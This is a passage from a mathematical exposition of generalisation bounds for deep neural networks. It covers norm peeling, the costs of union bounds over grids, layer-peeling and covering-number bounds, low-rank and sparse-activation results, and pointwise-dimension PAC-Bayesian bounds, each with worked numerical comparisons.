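
gap(f) ≤ ψ(max{2d(f), r₀}; δ / log₂(2R/r₀)).

For the proof, suppose first that R = 2^j r₀ for a whole number j. The radii r₀, 2r₀, 4r₀, …, R define j + 1 balls, and j + 1 equals log₂(2R/r₀). Apply the assumption to each ball with failure probability δ/(j + 1). By the union bound, all j + 1 statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. If d(f) ≤ r₀, the statement for the innermost ball gives the result. Otherwise, let r be the smallest listed radius with d(f) ≤ r. The next smaller radius, r/2, is below d(f), so r is less than 2d(f). Since ψ does not decrease with r, the gap is at most ψ(2d(f); δ/(j + 1)). (For arguments above R, ψ keeps its value at R.)

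If R/r₀ is not a power of two, the list needs 1 + ⌈log₂(R/r₀)⌉ balls, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This number, which exceeds log₂(2R/r₀) by less than one, should replace the logarithm in the lemma. Xu and Zeevi originally state only that either d(f) ≤ r₀ or the bound holds, so they need neither the innermost ball nor this correction.

For the Frobenius ball, d(W) is ‖W‖_F and ψ is the fixed-ball bound. Let C(r) be the complexity term for radius r, taking the smaller of the linear and logarithmic forms wherever both apply. With m balls, the peeled bound is

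gap(W) ≤ C(max{2‖W‖_F, r₀}) + √(log(m/δ) / (2n)).

### The cost of the union bound

With R = 1,024 and r₀ = 1, the list contains 11 balls, which divide the weight settings into an innermost ball and ten shells around it. Splitting δ = 0.05 equally among the balls gives the bound for each one a failure probability of about 0.0045. With a million examples, this raises the confidence term from 0.0012 to 0.0016.

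The increase is small because the number of balls grows with the logarithm of R/r₀ and enters the bound only through its own logarithm. Even R = 10¹⁰⁰ would require only 334 balls and give a confidence term of 0.0021.

The shares of δ need not be equal. The fractions 1/(k(k + 1)) for k = 1, 2, 3, … add up to 1, so the k-th ball in an infinite list can receive δ/(k(k + 1)), and no upper limit R is necessary. With r₀ = 1, a network of norm 10 lies in the fifth ball, which has radius 16, a share of δ/30 and a confidence term of 0.0018.

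### Finer shells for deep networks

The lemma also rounds the norm up by as much as a factor of 2, which in a deep network can increase the bound far more than the union bound does. The linear form of the complexity term is proportional to KR = BL(R/√L)^L, so doubling the radius multiplies it by 2^L, or 1,024 for ten layers. The size of the increase depends on where the norm falls between two radii. A ten-layer network of norm √10 is assigned the radius 4, which makes its linear bound 10.5 times as large as it would be at its own norm. At norm 4.01 the radius is 8, and the factor is almost 1,000.

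A smaller ratio between successive radii fixes this. With a ratio of 1 + 1/L, rounding multiplies the linear bound by at most (1 + 1/L)^L, which is less than e at any depth. For ten layers, covering the range from 1 to 1,024 then takes 73 shells plus the innermost ball. The following table uses the same case, with δ = 0.05 and a million training examples.

| Ratio between radii | Number of balls | Largest rounding factor in the linear form | Confidence term |
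|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1,024 | 0.0016 |
| 1.1 | 74 | 2.59 | 0.0019 |
| 1.01 | 698 | 1.10 | 0.0022 |
| 1.001 | 6,936 | 1.01 | 0.0024 |

Even thousands of balls add little to the confidence term, so there is no good reason to accept a large rounding factor.

Doubling loosens the logarithmic form much less, because it adds at most L log 2, or 6.9 for ten layers, to log(3βKR). Ignoring constants, the complexity term rises from 0.39 to at most 0.47 at norm 10, and from 0.18 to at most 0.32 at norm √10. With a ratio of 1.1 instead of 2, these values are at most 0.40 and 0.21.

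### Margins and separate layer norms

The margin γ of the ramp loss, which determines β = 1/γ, raises the same difficulty as the radius, because we would like to choose it after seeing how confidently the trained network classifies its examples. We therefore list margins as well, for example 1, 1/2, 1/4, ..., 1/1,024, and apply the fixed-ball bound to every pair of a radius and a margin. After training, we round the desired margin down to the nearest listed value. This does not raise the training loss, because the ramp loss never increases when its margin shrinks. The constant β at most doubles, which at most doubles the linear complexity term and adds at most log 2 inside the logarithmic one. With 74 radii and 11 margins there are 814 pairs, and the confidence term is 0.0022.

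Bounds that contain the norm of each layer separately require a grid with one dimension per layer. With 74 values for each of ten layers, the grid has about 5 × 10¹⁸ points, but the logarithm of this number is only 43, and the confidence term is 0.0048. For a fixed number of values per layer, this term grows roughly with the square root of the depth.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use a grid of this kind. Their bound depends on the margin, on the size ‖X‖ of the training inputs (the square root of the sum of their squared lengths), and on two norms for each layer. One is the spectral norm s_i. The other, b_i, is the sum of the lengths of the rows of W_i − M_i, where M_i is a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as zero or the identity. They first prove the bound with limits on all these quantities set beforehand, then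 extend it to every network and margin at once. The grid halves the margin from one value to the next and raises the layer norms in equal steps of 1/L. The margins receive shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and every other quantity receives shares 1/(k(k + 1)). Multiplying the shares gives each grid point its part of δ. In the confidence term, log(1/δ) then becomes

log(1/δ) + log(2n/γ) + 2 log(2 + ‖X‖) + 2 Σ_i log(2 + L b_i) + 2 Σ_i log(2 + L s_i).

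For the same ten 32 × 32 identity matrices, with M_i = 0, γ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a million inputs of length 1, each s_i is 1 and each b_i is 32. The expression is about 197, compared with 3.0 for log(1/δ) alone, so the confidence term in their bound rises from 0.004 to 0.030.

Rounding in equal steps adds at most 1/L to each norm. If every spectral norm is at least 1, this multiplies their product by less than e. The factor can be much larger when the norms are smaller. In a ten-layer network where every spectral norm is 0.1, adding 1/L doubles each norm, so the products of nine spectral norms in the bound can grow 512-fold. A geometric grid avoids this, but it needs a positive lower limit on the norm of every layer.

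Rescaling ReLU layers can reduce the whole grid to one dimension. The PAC-Bayesian proof of Neyshabur and colleagues rescales the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm s, and only s needs a grid. PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to networks with random noise in their weights and compare the distribution of the noisy weights with a prior chosen before training. The best noise level depends on s, which is known only after training, so the proof sets the noise level from a grid value within s/L of s. This changes s^(L−1) by at most a factor of e.

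This grid needs at most about L n^(1/(2L)) values, or about 20 for ten layers and a million examples, because the useful range of s is narrow. If B s^L is less than γ/2, the network's outputs are too small for any example to reach the margin γ, so the training margin loss is 1 and the bound is trivially true. If B s^L exceeds γ√n/2, the complexity term is greater than 1, so the bound is again trivial.

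Bartlett and colleagues remark that such balancing would slightly improve their bound, but avoid it because the rescaled matrices are harder to interpret when the reference matrices are not zero. The one-dimensional grid remains a standard tool. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, list the same steps for deriving existing spectral-norm bounds: choosing the noise level for one grid value, deriving the bound for nearby networks, and taking a union bound over the grid.

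### Why the radii need a floor

If δ is split equally among the balls, the list has to stop at some smallest radius, because repeated halving never reaches zero and each ball in an infinite list would get a share of zero. Unequal shares such as δ/(k(k + 1)) allow an infinite list that starts at R and shrinks towards zero, but the confidence term then grows without limit as the norm approaches zero.

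A floor has little effect on the bound if the complexity term is already negligible there. In the running example, a ball of radius 1 has KR = 0.0001. The linear complexity term, including its constant, is about 0.00009, far below the confidence term of 0.0016. Using smaller balls for networks with smaller norms would barely tighten the bound.

Li and Xu choose the floor R/2^n, so the radius in their bound is proportional to max{‖W‖_F, R/2^n}. With n = 1,000,000 examples and R = 1,024, for example, a network stored in double precision can fall below this floor only if all its weights are zero. The list contains n + 1 balls, and dividing δ equally among them would still give a small confidence term, 0.0029 for the same n and δ = 0.05.

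Their proof divides the prior instead of δ, constructing one prior for each radius and averaging them with equal weights. The averaged prior gives any neighbourhood at least 1/(n + 1) of the mass that the prior for the appropriate radius gives it. The pointwise dimension, the logarithm of one over the prior probability of a small ball around the network, therefore rises by at most log(n + 1), or 13.8 for a million examples. Their bound on the pointwise dimension allows log n for every layer, a total of 138 for ten layers, which is small compared with the metric entropy of about 80,000 found earlier for a net of the whole ball.

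### Peeling by norm and peeling by variance

Xu and Zeevi focus mainly on other choices of d, such as the variance or the mean square of the loss. Peeling by these gives the faster rates described in the previous section. The variance measures how much the loss differs between examples, so it can be almost zero even for a network with large weights, if the network classifies nearly every example with a wide margin. The norm can be computed from the trained weights, but the variance depends on the unknown distribution and has to be estimated from the sample.

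Local Rademacher analysis, the older way to exploit small variance, requires that ψ grow no faster than √r and that d(f) be at most a constant times the expected value of f. It summarises ψ by a single number r*, the solution of r = ψ(r) when that constant is 1. For a loss with expected value μ above r*, it gives a bound of order √(r*μ), whereas the peeling lemma gives ψ(2μ). The difference can be large for rich sets of functions. With metric entropy 1/ε, for example, ψ(r) is of order r^(1/4)/√n and r* is n^(−2/3). At μ = 0.05 and a million examples, the older bound is about 0.0022 and the peeled bound about 0.0006, ignoring constants and confidence terms.

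When d is the mean square of the loss and the number of weights is fixed, ψ is proportional to √r up to logarithmic factors, and the two methods give bounds of the same order. The older theorem does not cover peeling by norm, because the linear complexity term grows like r^L and neither a small norm nor a small expected loss implies the other. The lemma requires only that ψ never decrease with r.

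The bound still depends on the number of weights after peeling by norm. In the running example, reducing the radius from 1,024 to √10 lowers log(3βKR) from 61 to 3.4, but the logarithm is still multiplied by p = 10,000.

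## Bounds that use products of norms instead of the parameter count

The factor √p enters the fixed-ball bound because the proof covers the weights. A net for the ball has to separate weight settings in all p dimensions, even when they give almost the same outputs on the sample. For linear predictors w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ M, no net is necessary. The weight vector that correlates best with the random signs s_i points in the direction of Σ s_i x_i, so

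sup_w Σ s_i (w·x_i) = M ‖Σ s_i x_i‖.

The signs are independent, so the cross terms in the squared length of Σ s_i x_i average to zero, and the expected length is at most B√n in any dimension. Multiplying by M/n gives the complexity bound MB/√n mentioned earlier, which does not contain p. Two methods give similar bounds for deep networks, with a product of layer norms in place of the parameter count. Layer peeling removes one layer at a time until only Σ s_i x_i remains. The other method covers the network's outputs on the sample instead of its weights.

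### Layer peeling

Consider ReLU networks with a scalar output, and write Π_F for the largest product of the layers' Frobenius norms in the set. In their 2015 paper, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro start from the output layer. If f(x) is the vector that enters the last activation, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|Σ s_i W_L σ(f(x_i))| ≤ ‖W_L‖_F ‖Σ s_i σ(f(x_i))‖.

The standard contraction principle lets us remove σ from the right-hand side if we multiply the expected supremum by 2. This leaves the same expression for a network with one fewer layer. Repeating this step L times gives a bound on the Rademacher complexity of order 2^L B Π_F/√n.

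Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, point out that the factor of 2 is in general unavoidable in a single step. Over ten layers, these factors multiply to 1,024. With R = √10 and a million examples, the bound is then 1.02, which is vacuous, even though Π_F is 1.

Golowich and colleagues reduced 2^L to order √L by peeling inside an exponential. By Jensen's inequality, every λ > 0 satisfies

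n Rad ≤ (1/λ) log E sup_W exp(λ Σ s_i f_W(x_i)).

Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but the twos now accumulate inside the logarithm, where they contribute only L log 2.

To peel a hidden layer, let V be its matrix, with rows v_j and Frobenius norm at most r. Since σ(cz) = cσ(z) for c > 0, the squared length of Σ s_i σ(V f(x_i)) equals

Σ_j ‖v_j‖² (Σ_i s_i σ(u_j·f(x_i)))², where u_j = v_j/‖v_j‖.

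The squared row lengths add up to at most r², so this is largest when one row has length r and all the others are zero. The length of a vector then reduces to the absolute value of a single number z. Because exp(λ|z|) ≤ exp(λz) + exp(−λz), and flipping all the signs s_i doesn't change the average, dropping the absolute value introduces a factor of 2. The contraction principle then removes σ without adding another factor, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality leaves r‖Σ s_i f(x_i)‖ in the exponent.

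After the last layer, the bound is

n Rad ≤ (1/λ) log(2^L E exp(λ Π_F ‖Σ s_i x_i‖)).

Flipping one sign changes the length of Σ s_i x_i by at most 2B, so this length is sub-Gaussian around its mean with size B√n. The right-hand side is therefore at most

L log 2/λ + Π_F B√n + λ Π_F² B² n/2.

Choosing the best λ and dividing by n gives

Rad ≤ B Π_F (√(2L log 2) + 1)/√n.

For ten layers, the factor in brackets is 4.72.

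This theorem assumes a separate norm bound for each layer, but rescaling the layers to equal norms extends it to the joint ball, with Π_F = (R/√L)^L. In the running example, the complexity is then at most 472 for R = 10 and 0.0047 for R = √10, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 from the logarithmic parameter-count bound. For R = √10, doubling the complexity for symmetrisation and adding the confidence term at δ = 0.01 gives a generalisation gap of at most 0.011, with no constants omitted. Parameter counting gave 0.22.

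### Removing the dependence on depth

For some networks, even the factor √L is unnecessary. If every layer after the first is a single positive number, the network computes σ(w·x), where the length of w is the product of the layer norms. The class of such networks has complexity of order BΠ_F/√n at any depth. Golowich and colleagues show that a very deep network with a moderate Π_F must contain a layer that is almost this simple.

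Their argument uses singular values, which are a matrix's stretch factors along perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm, and their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm. Suppose the product of the layers' spectral norms, Π_s, is at least Γ. The ratios ‖W_l‖_F/‖W_l‖ are all at least 1 and multiply to at most Π_F/Γ, so one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (Π_F/Γ)^(1/r). For large r, this is close to 1, and that layer has only one sizeable singular value. Setting its other singular values to zero changes the output by at most

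B Π_s √(4 log(Π_F/Γ)/r).

The simplified layer passes on a single number, so everything above it is a Lipschitz function of one variable. Allowing all such functions multiplies the complexity of the lower layers by at most a power of log n. Those layers contribute about √(r/n) and the simplification about 1/√r, which makes the best r about √n and the bound of order n^(−1/4). For a loss with Lipschitz constant β, the final bound is a constant times

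βBΠ_F · min{log^(3/4)(n) √(log(Π_F/Γ)) / n^(1/4), √(L/n)},

where any logarithm below 1 counts as 1. With a million examples, and ignoring constants, the depth-free expression is smaller only for networks with more than about 50,000 layers. Its interest is theoretical: it shows that a guarantee can be independent of both width and depth if Π_F stays bounded. This condition is demanding, because Frobenius norms of 2 in every layer already make Π_F equal to 2^L.

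### What lower bounds rule out

The product of norms cannot be removed from a bound on the outputs. Suppose all n inputs are the same vector of length B. On this vector, the networks in the set can output any value from 0 to BΠ_F. The Rademacher complexity is then about 0.4BΠ_F/√n for large n, because the best output is BΠ_F when the random signs have a positive sum and 0 otherwise.

Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, βBΠ_F/√n, for networks followed by a β-Lipschitz loss. They also show that limiting only the spectral norms cannot give a bound independent of width, because an additional factor √h is unavoidable for networks of width h. For more than one layer, however, their construction requires an activation that does not act on each entry separately, which excludes ReLU. Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound that covers ReLU networks with a limit on Π_s,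 but it is only of order BΠ_s/√n.

Another norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Golowich and colleagues prove an upper bound for this norm with a factor of √(L + 1 + log d), where d is the input dimension, and their proof also works for activations such as tanh. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, pair this upper bound with a lower bound for ReLU networks, which can represent linear functions because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Both bounds are proportional to the product of the norms divided by √n.

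For R = 10 in the running example, the repeated-input argument gives a complexity of about 40, far above the parameter-count bound of 0.39. The two values are compatible because outputs in this ball reach 100,000, while the loss never exceeds 1. The logarithmic form uses this limit on the loss, but layer peeling does not.

### Covering the outputs instead of the weights

Bartlett and colleagues also use covering numbers and chaining, but their nets consist of possible outputs on the training sample. Let the rows of X be the n feature vectors that enter a layer with weight matrix W, so that the layer computes XWᵀ. This product is a sum of matrices, one for each weight. The matrix for W_ji has W_ji times the i-th column of X as its j-th column and zeros elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the Frobenius norms of these matrices add up to at most b‖X‖_F, where b is the sum of the Euclidean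 norms of the rows of W.

For an h × h matrix, XWᵀ is therefore a weighted average of matrices from a list of 2h² candidates, each of size b‖X‖_F. The number 2h² counts one column of X, one output position and one sign per candidate. An argument due to Bernard Maurey approximates such an average by a short one. Draw k candidates at random, using the weights as probabilities. The mean squared distance between their plain average and XWᵀ is at most b²‖X‖_F²/k, so at least one draw comes within b‖X‖_F/√k. There are at most (2h²)^k possible draws, which gives a metric entropy of at most

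⌈b²‖X‖_F²/ε²⌉ log(2h²).

An error of b‖X‖_F/10 requires 100 candidates regardless of the matrix's dimensions, which affect only the logarithm.

The next step carries these nets through the network. For each approximation of the first layer's output, build a net for the second layer's output, and so on. The sizes of the nets multiply, so their entropies add. An error made at layer i can grow by at most the product of the spectral norms above it. Let η_i be the resulting error in the final output, s_i the spectral norm of layer i and b_i its sum of row lengths. Apart from the factor log(2h²), layer i needs an entropy of c_i²/η_i², where c_i = ‖X‖_F Π_s b_i/s_i and X now contains the network's inputs. The errors η_i may add up to ε. The total entropy is smallest when each η_i is proportional to c_i^(2/3), and it is then at most

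(‖X‖_F² Π_s² log(2h²)/ε²) · (Σ_i (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))³.

With distances measured by the root-mean-square difference per example, this entropy is proportional to 1/ε², so chaining improves the rate itself, from n^(−1/4) to log n/√n, and not just a logarithmic factor. For a margin γ, the complexity term is, up to logarithms,

BΠ_s (Σ_i (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2) / (γ√n).

The reference matrices are zero here, so each b_i is at least s_i and the sum contributes a factor of at least L^(3/2). Even if BΠ_s/γ = 1, the bound is then vacuous for networks with more than 100 layers trained on a million examples.

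The PAC-Bayesian proof of Neyshabur and colleagues reaches a similar result without covering numbers. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to every weight and use a Gaussian prior centred at zero with the same τ. The complexity of the trained network is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, at most ‖W‖_F²/(2τ²), so the noise should be as large as the margin permits. A noise matrix of width h has a spectral norm of about τ√h, up to logarithms. By the perturbation bound described earlier, τ can then be of order γ/(BL√h s^(L−1)) when every layer has spectral norm s. The result is a complexity term of order

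BΠ_s L √(h Σ_i ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖²) / (γ√n),

again up to logarithms. Bartlett and colleagues derive this from their own bound using the inequality b_i ≤ √h ‖W_i‖_F, and Neyshabur and colleagues agree that the covering bound is strictly better.

### When each bound is smaller

The following table compares the complexity terms for three networks, each with ten layers of width 32 and a scalar output, with B = β = 1 and a million examples. The terms use each network's own norms and omit absolute constants. Those for the sparse-approximation and PAC-Bayes bounds also omit logarithmic factors.

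| Weights | Joint norm | Layer peeling | Sparse approximation | PAC-Bayes | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry of 1 in each layer | √10 | 0.0047 | 0.032 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| One entry of √10 in each layer | 10 | 472 | 3,200 | 18,000 | 0.39 |
| Nine identity matrices, then a row of length 1 | 17 | 28,000 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.45 |

Layer peeling gives its best bounds when every layer acts in a single direction and the norms are small. It gives a very large bound for the identity matrices, because nine Frobenius norms of √32 multiply to about six million. The spectral-norm bounds avoid that product, but Neyshabur and colleagues calculate that even in the most favourable case, where BΠ_s/γ is about 1, their bound can improve on a parameter count only if ‖W_i‖_F/‖W_i‖ is well below √(h/L). For width 32 and ten layers, √(h/L) is 1.8, while the ratio can be as large as 5.7.

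Within the Frobenius ball, the layer-peeling and parameter-count bounds are equal at R ≈ 4.7, where both give 0.27. More generally, they are equal when βB(R/√L)^L is about 58, which means the largest possible output is about 58 times the margin. The number of examples does not affect this crossing point because both complexity terms are proportional to 1/√n. Above it, the peeling bound grows with the tenth power of R and becomes vacuous at R ≈ 5.4, whereas the parameter-count bound depends on R only through a logarithm.

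Layer peeling compares better with the parameter-count bound as layers get wider. With layers of width 1,000, the network has about 10 million weights, and for R = √10 the parameter-count term rises from 0.18 to 5.8, while the peeling bound stays at 0.0047. The bounds now cross where the largest output is about 2,200 times the margin, but with a million examples both are above 10 at that point. For networks this wide, layer peeling therefore gives the smaller value wherever either bound is informative.

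The very small value for R = √10 applies to a restricted set of networks. Their outputs never exceed 1, and an output can reach 1/2 only if the product of the ten ratios ‖W_l‖/‖W_l‖_F is at least 1/2. The geometric mean of these ratios is then at least 0.93, so a typical layer has at least about 87% of its squared Frobenius norm in a single direction and passes little more than one number to the next layer.

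### One Frobenius norm instead of L

Magen and Shamir showed in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) that a bound independent of width and depth needs a Frobenius norm only for the first layer. For the other layers, the product of spectral norms is enough, and the activation can be any Lipschitz function that maps zero to zero.

Let F be the limit on the first layer's Frobenius norm, S the product of the other layers' spectral norms, and ε the desired complexity, with inputs of length at most 1. The squared singular values of the first layer add up to at most F², so at most (SF/ε)² of them exceed ε/S. Dropping the rest changes the output by at most ε. The remaining layers then compute some S-Lipschitz function on a space of at most (SF/ε)² dimensions, and the proof covers all such functions at once. This takes a sample size of

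(SF/ε)^(c(SF/ε)²)

for some constant c. With SF = 1, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, this is 10¹⁰⁰ examples. The theorem settles which norms have to be finite, but it gives no usable guarantee.

Magen and Shamir also prove that exponential growth is unavoidable for a single layer followed by an arbitrary Lipschitz function. Golowich and colleagues remark that their argument easily extends to networks with vector outputs followed by a Lipschitz loss, but the lower bound shows that this cannot hold for every such loss. The guarantee is much weaker than for scalar outputs when the loss mixes the outputs in complicated ways.

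The same paper shows that there may be no size-independent bound when the Frobenius-norm ball of radius 1 is centred at a fixed non-zero matrix instead of at zero, even if that matrix has a small spectral norm. For some choices of the matrix and of a 1-Lipschitz function applied after it, weights in the ball can fit every labelling of arbitrarily many points.

Magen and Shamir obtain a width-independent bound with the usual 1/√n rate for activations that act on each entry separately, including those such as tanh that do not satisfy σ(cz) = cσ(z). The bound contains a factor of (log n)^(3(L − 1)/2), which is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for L = 10 layers and n = 10⁶ examples.

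### Low-rank layers

A weight matrix of rank r has r non-zero singular values, and if these all equal 1, its Frobenius norm is √r. Layer peeling multiplies these norms across the L layers, so its bound requires a number of examples proportional to r^L. *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio, 2024) avoids this multiplication with a chain rule for Gaussian complexity, which uses Gaussian variables in place of the random signs in Rademacher complexity.

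For a layer on top of a smaller network, the chain rule bounds the complexity by the sum of two terms. One is C₁ times the layer's spectral norm times the complexity of the smaller network. The other is C₂ times the diameter of the set of feature vectors that the smaller network can produce on the sample, times a measure of the new layer's own richness. The diameter depends only on the smallest rank among the lower layers, so ranks do not multiply. Applying the rule to every layer gives a complexity of order

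C₁^L BΠ_s L r √(h/n).

Pinto and colleagues believe that C₁^L is an artefact of the proof, but at present it makes the bound useless. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) note in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that C₁ accumulates constants from generic chaining and the majorizing measure theorem, and they estimate that it is at least 11. For ten layers, C₁^L is then at least 25.9 billion.

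Ledent and colleagues do not need such a factor. They choose a threshold and split each weight matrix into a part with the singular values above it and a part with the rest. The upper part has low rank and takes only about 2h numbers per unit of rank to describe, so they cover it by counting parameters. The lower part has a small Frobenius norm, so they cover it with a norm-based net. The compromise between the two methods is controlled by an exponent q between 0 and 2, through the sum of the singular values raised to the power q. This sum approaches the rank as q goes to 0 and equals the squared Frobenius norm at q = 2. One can choose q separately for each layer after training. At q = 0, the required number of examples is of order hrL² up to logarithms, compared with h²L² for a full parameter count. The product of spectral norms appears only inside logarithms in this case.

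For ten 32 × 32 layers of rank 4 with non-zero singular values of 1, and a million examples, layer peeling gives 4.8. The sparse-approximation and PAC-Bayes bounds give at most 0.36, the parameter count 0.32, and the bound of Pinto and colleagues 0.23 if one ignores C₁^L. Ledent and colleagues' bound gives 0.11. (These figures again omit constants, and the figures other than those for layer peeling and the parameter count omit logarithms.)

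Linear networks, which have no activation function, show why low rank is relevant to the Frobenius ball. Such a network computes a single matrix A, the product of its layers. Ledent and colleagues note that if the hidden layers are wide enough, the smallest squared joint norm among all factorisations of A into L layers is L Σ_i σ_i^(2/L), where the σ_i are the singular values of A. With L = 10 and R = 10, the ball therefore contains a factorisation of A if and only if Σ_i σ_i^(1/5) ≤ 10. If A has rank one, its singular value can be as large as 100,000, but if A has ten equal singular values, they can be at most 1. Weight decay in a deep linear network thus acts almost like a penalty on the rank of A.

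For these networks, they prove a complexity term of order

√((R²/L)^(L/(L+1)) (d_in + d_out)/n)

when βB = 1, where d_in and d_out are the input and output dimensions. With 32 inputs and 32 outputs, this is 0.008 for R = √10 and 0.023 for R = 10. It grows roughly in proportion to R instead of R^L. Much of the improvement comes from the linear structure, since counting the 1,024 entries of A directly would already give about 0.032. The proof treats the whole network as one matrix, so it does not extend to ReLU networks.

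### Sparse activation

A network can also be simple because each input activates only a few of its units. Li and colleagues analyse this case for one hidden layer of h ReLU units, at most k of which are active on any given input. Different inputs may activate different units. Let A be the limit on the product of a unit's outer weight, the length of its inner weight vector and the length of the input, and let b be the corresponding limit on its bias. They bound the Rademacher complexity by

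C A min{k, √(hk/n) log^(3/2)(2n)} + kb/√n.

The main step is to count activations. If unit j is active on n_j training examples, the numbers n_j add up to at most kn. When b ≤ A, a single chaining argument covering all values of n_j at once bounds each unit's correlation with the random signs by A√n_j, up to logarithmic factors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of √n_j over all h units by √(hkn). Dividing by n gives √(hk/n), whereas bounding each unit separately without using sparsity gives a term of order h/√n.

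Their lower bound matches this up to the logarithmic factor. It uses about h/k perpendicular input directions, each with its own cluster of k identical units. An input in one direction activates only that cluster, and the sign of each cluster's output can be set independently. With n examples spread evenly, about nk/h fall in each direction, and their random signs add up to about √(nk/h) in absolute value. Each cluster contributes kA times this amount, so the total over all clusters, divided by n, is of order A√(hk/n).

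With h = 10,000, k = 100, A = 1, b = 0 and a million examples, sparsity reduces the main term from 10 to 1. But log^(3/2)(2n) is about 55, so the simpler bound is still smaller at this size. Whether the logarithm is necessary remains open.

The set of inputs on which sparsity must hold also matters. If all biases are zero and at most k units are active at every point of a ball around the origin, then at most 2k units have non-zero weights. This is because the ball contains a point x at which all units with non-zero weights have non-zero input. Each of these units is active at either x or −x, and at most k units are active at each point. The complexity is then of order kA/√n, with no dependence on width. With biases comparable to A, the complexity depends on width again, because each cluster can be made to respond only within its own small region of the ball.

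## Chaining bounds specific to the trained network

The fixed-ball bound, even after dyadic peeling, gives the same value for any two networks with the same joint norm. One may have only a few non-zero weights while the other uses all of them, but the supremum bounds both by the worst case for the most complicated network in the ball. Hoeffding's inequality for a single network avoids the supremum but does not hold for a network that training has selected. *Simultaneous Pointwise Majorization for Mixed Tail Processes* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) describes the aim of getting bounds that are specific to each network and still hold after training, through a single event of probability at least 1 − δ on which every member of the set satisfies its own bound.

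For countably many networks, unequal shares of δ are enough. Choose positive numbers π(W) that add up to 1, and allow network W a failure probability of π(W)δ. The union bound then gives, for all W together,

gap(W) ≤ √((log(1/π(W)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

A network with prior probability 1/2 has a complexity term of only log 2, about 0.7, however many other networks there are. This fails for a Frobenius ball, because a prior spread over the ball gives each single network probability zero. The bound can instead use the prior probability of a neighbourhood around the network.

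### Pointwise dimension

Let B(W, ε) be the set of networks within distance ε of W. The pointwise dimension of W at scale ε is

D(W, ε) = log(1/π(B(W, ε))).

Under the uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1, the points within ε of an interior point have total mass 2ε, so the pointwise dimension there is log(1/(2ε)), which is 3.9 for ε = 0.01. At either end of the interval, only half of this neighbourhood lies inside the interval, so the pointwise dimension rises to 4.6. Under the uniform prior on a cube with p coordinates, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, the pointwise dimension at an interior point is p log(1/(2ε)). It is called a dimension because it is proportional to p.

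If the prior instead puts half of its mass on the point 0 and spreads the rest uniformly, the dimension at 0 is at most 0.7 at every scale, and no other point's dimension rises by more than 0.7. A prior can therefore greatly reduce the dimension at some networks while barely increasing it at the others.

Geometers usually study the limit of D(W, ε)/log(1/ε) as ε shrinks to zero. Li and Xu argue that generalisation depends instead on the value at a finite scale, which can be much smaller than the limit suggests. For example, a rectangle of length 1 and width 0.001 is two-dimensional in the limit. But at ε = 0.01, the pointwise dimension at its centre is 3.9, the same as at the middle of the interval, because the width is much smaller than ε.

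### The one-shot bound

The first theorem of Li and Xu uses one scale for each network. It measures the distance between two networks by the difference between their generalisation gaps. Let m = ⌈log₂(4√n)⌉ + 1, which is 13 for a million examples. For any prior fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

gap(W) ≤ (5/4) inf_ε {ε + √((D(W, ε) + log(m/δ)) / (2n))}.

A small ε approximates W closely but leaves little prior mass nearby. The best compromise can differ from one network to the next.

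The proof starts from a PAC-Bayesian inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, every probability distribution μ over networks has an average gap of at most

(5/4) √((KL(μ, π) + log(m/δ)) / (2n)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and m counts the values of a tuning parameter in a union bound. Now let μ be the prior restricted to B(W, ε) and rescaled to have total mass 1. Its density relative to the prior is 1/π(B(W, ε)) throughout the neighbourhood, so the divergence is exactly D(W, ε). Every network in the neighbourhood has a gap within ε of gap(W), which means that gap(W) exceeds the average by at most ε. The inequality holds for all μ at once, so both W and ε may depend on the data. Li and Xu also show that, when the complexity and approximation terms are of similar size, no other choice of μ improves this argument by more than a constant factor, apart from a small additive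 term.

In the running example with R = √10, βKR is 10. Moving the weights by a distance r changes the gap by at most 2βKr, so B(W, ε) contains all networks in the Frobenius ball whose weights lie within ε/(2βK) of W. Under the uniform prior on the Frobenius ball, these networks have total mass at least (ε/(4βKR))^p, even if W lies on the boundary. At ε = 0.01, the pointwise dimension is therefore at most about 83,000. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.27, close to the 0.22 from a single net.

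Suppose we instead give half of the prior mass to networks whose non-zero weights all lie in 100 fixed positions, spread uniformly over the corresponding 100-dimensional ball. If training returns such a network, its dimension at ε = 0.001 is at most

log 2 + 100 log(4βKR/ε) ≈ 1,060,

and its bound is 0.030. For the remaining networks the bound stays at 0.27. We do not even have to guess the positions correctly. Dividing this half of the prior among all possible sets of 100 positions adds at most 561 to the dimension and raises the bound for a sparse network to 0.037. But the prior must still anticipate the kind of simplicity that training produces.

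### The multiscale bound

The second theorem of Li and Xu replaces the single scale with a chain. It uses the distance

d(W, W′) = √((1/n) Σ (ℓ_i(W) − ℓ_i(W′))² + E (ℓ(W) − ℓ(W′))²),

where ℓ_i(W) is the loss on the i-th training example and ℓ(W) the loss on a new one. This distance mixes the training sample with the unknown population and is never more than √2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

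gap(W) ≤ C inf_α {α + (1/√n) ∫ √D(W, ε) dε} + C √(log(2 log(2n)/δ) / n),

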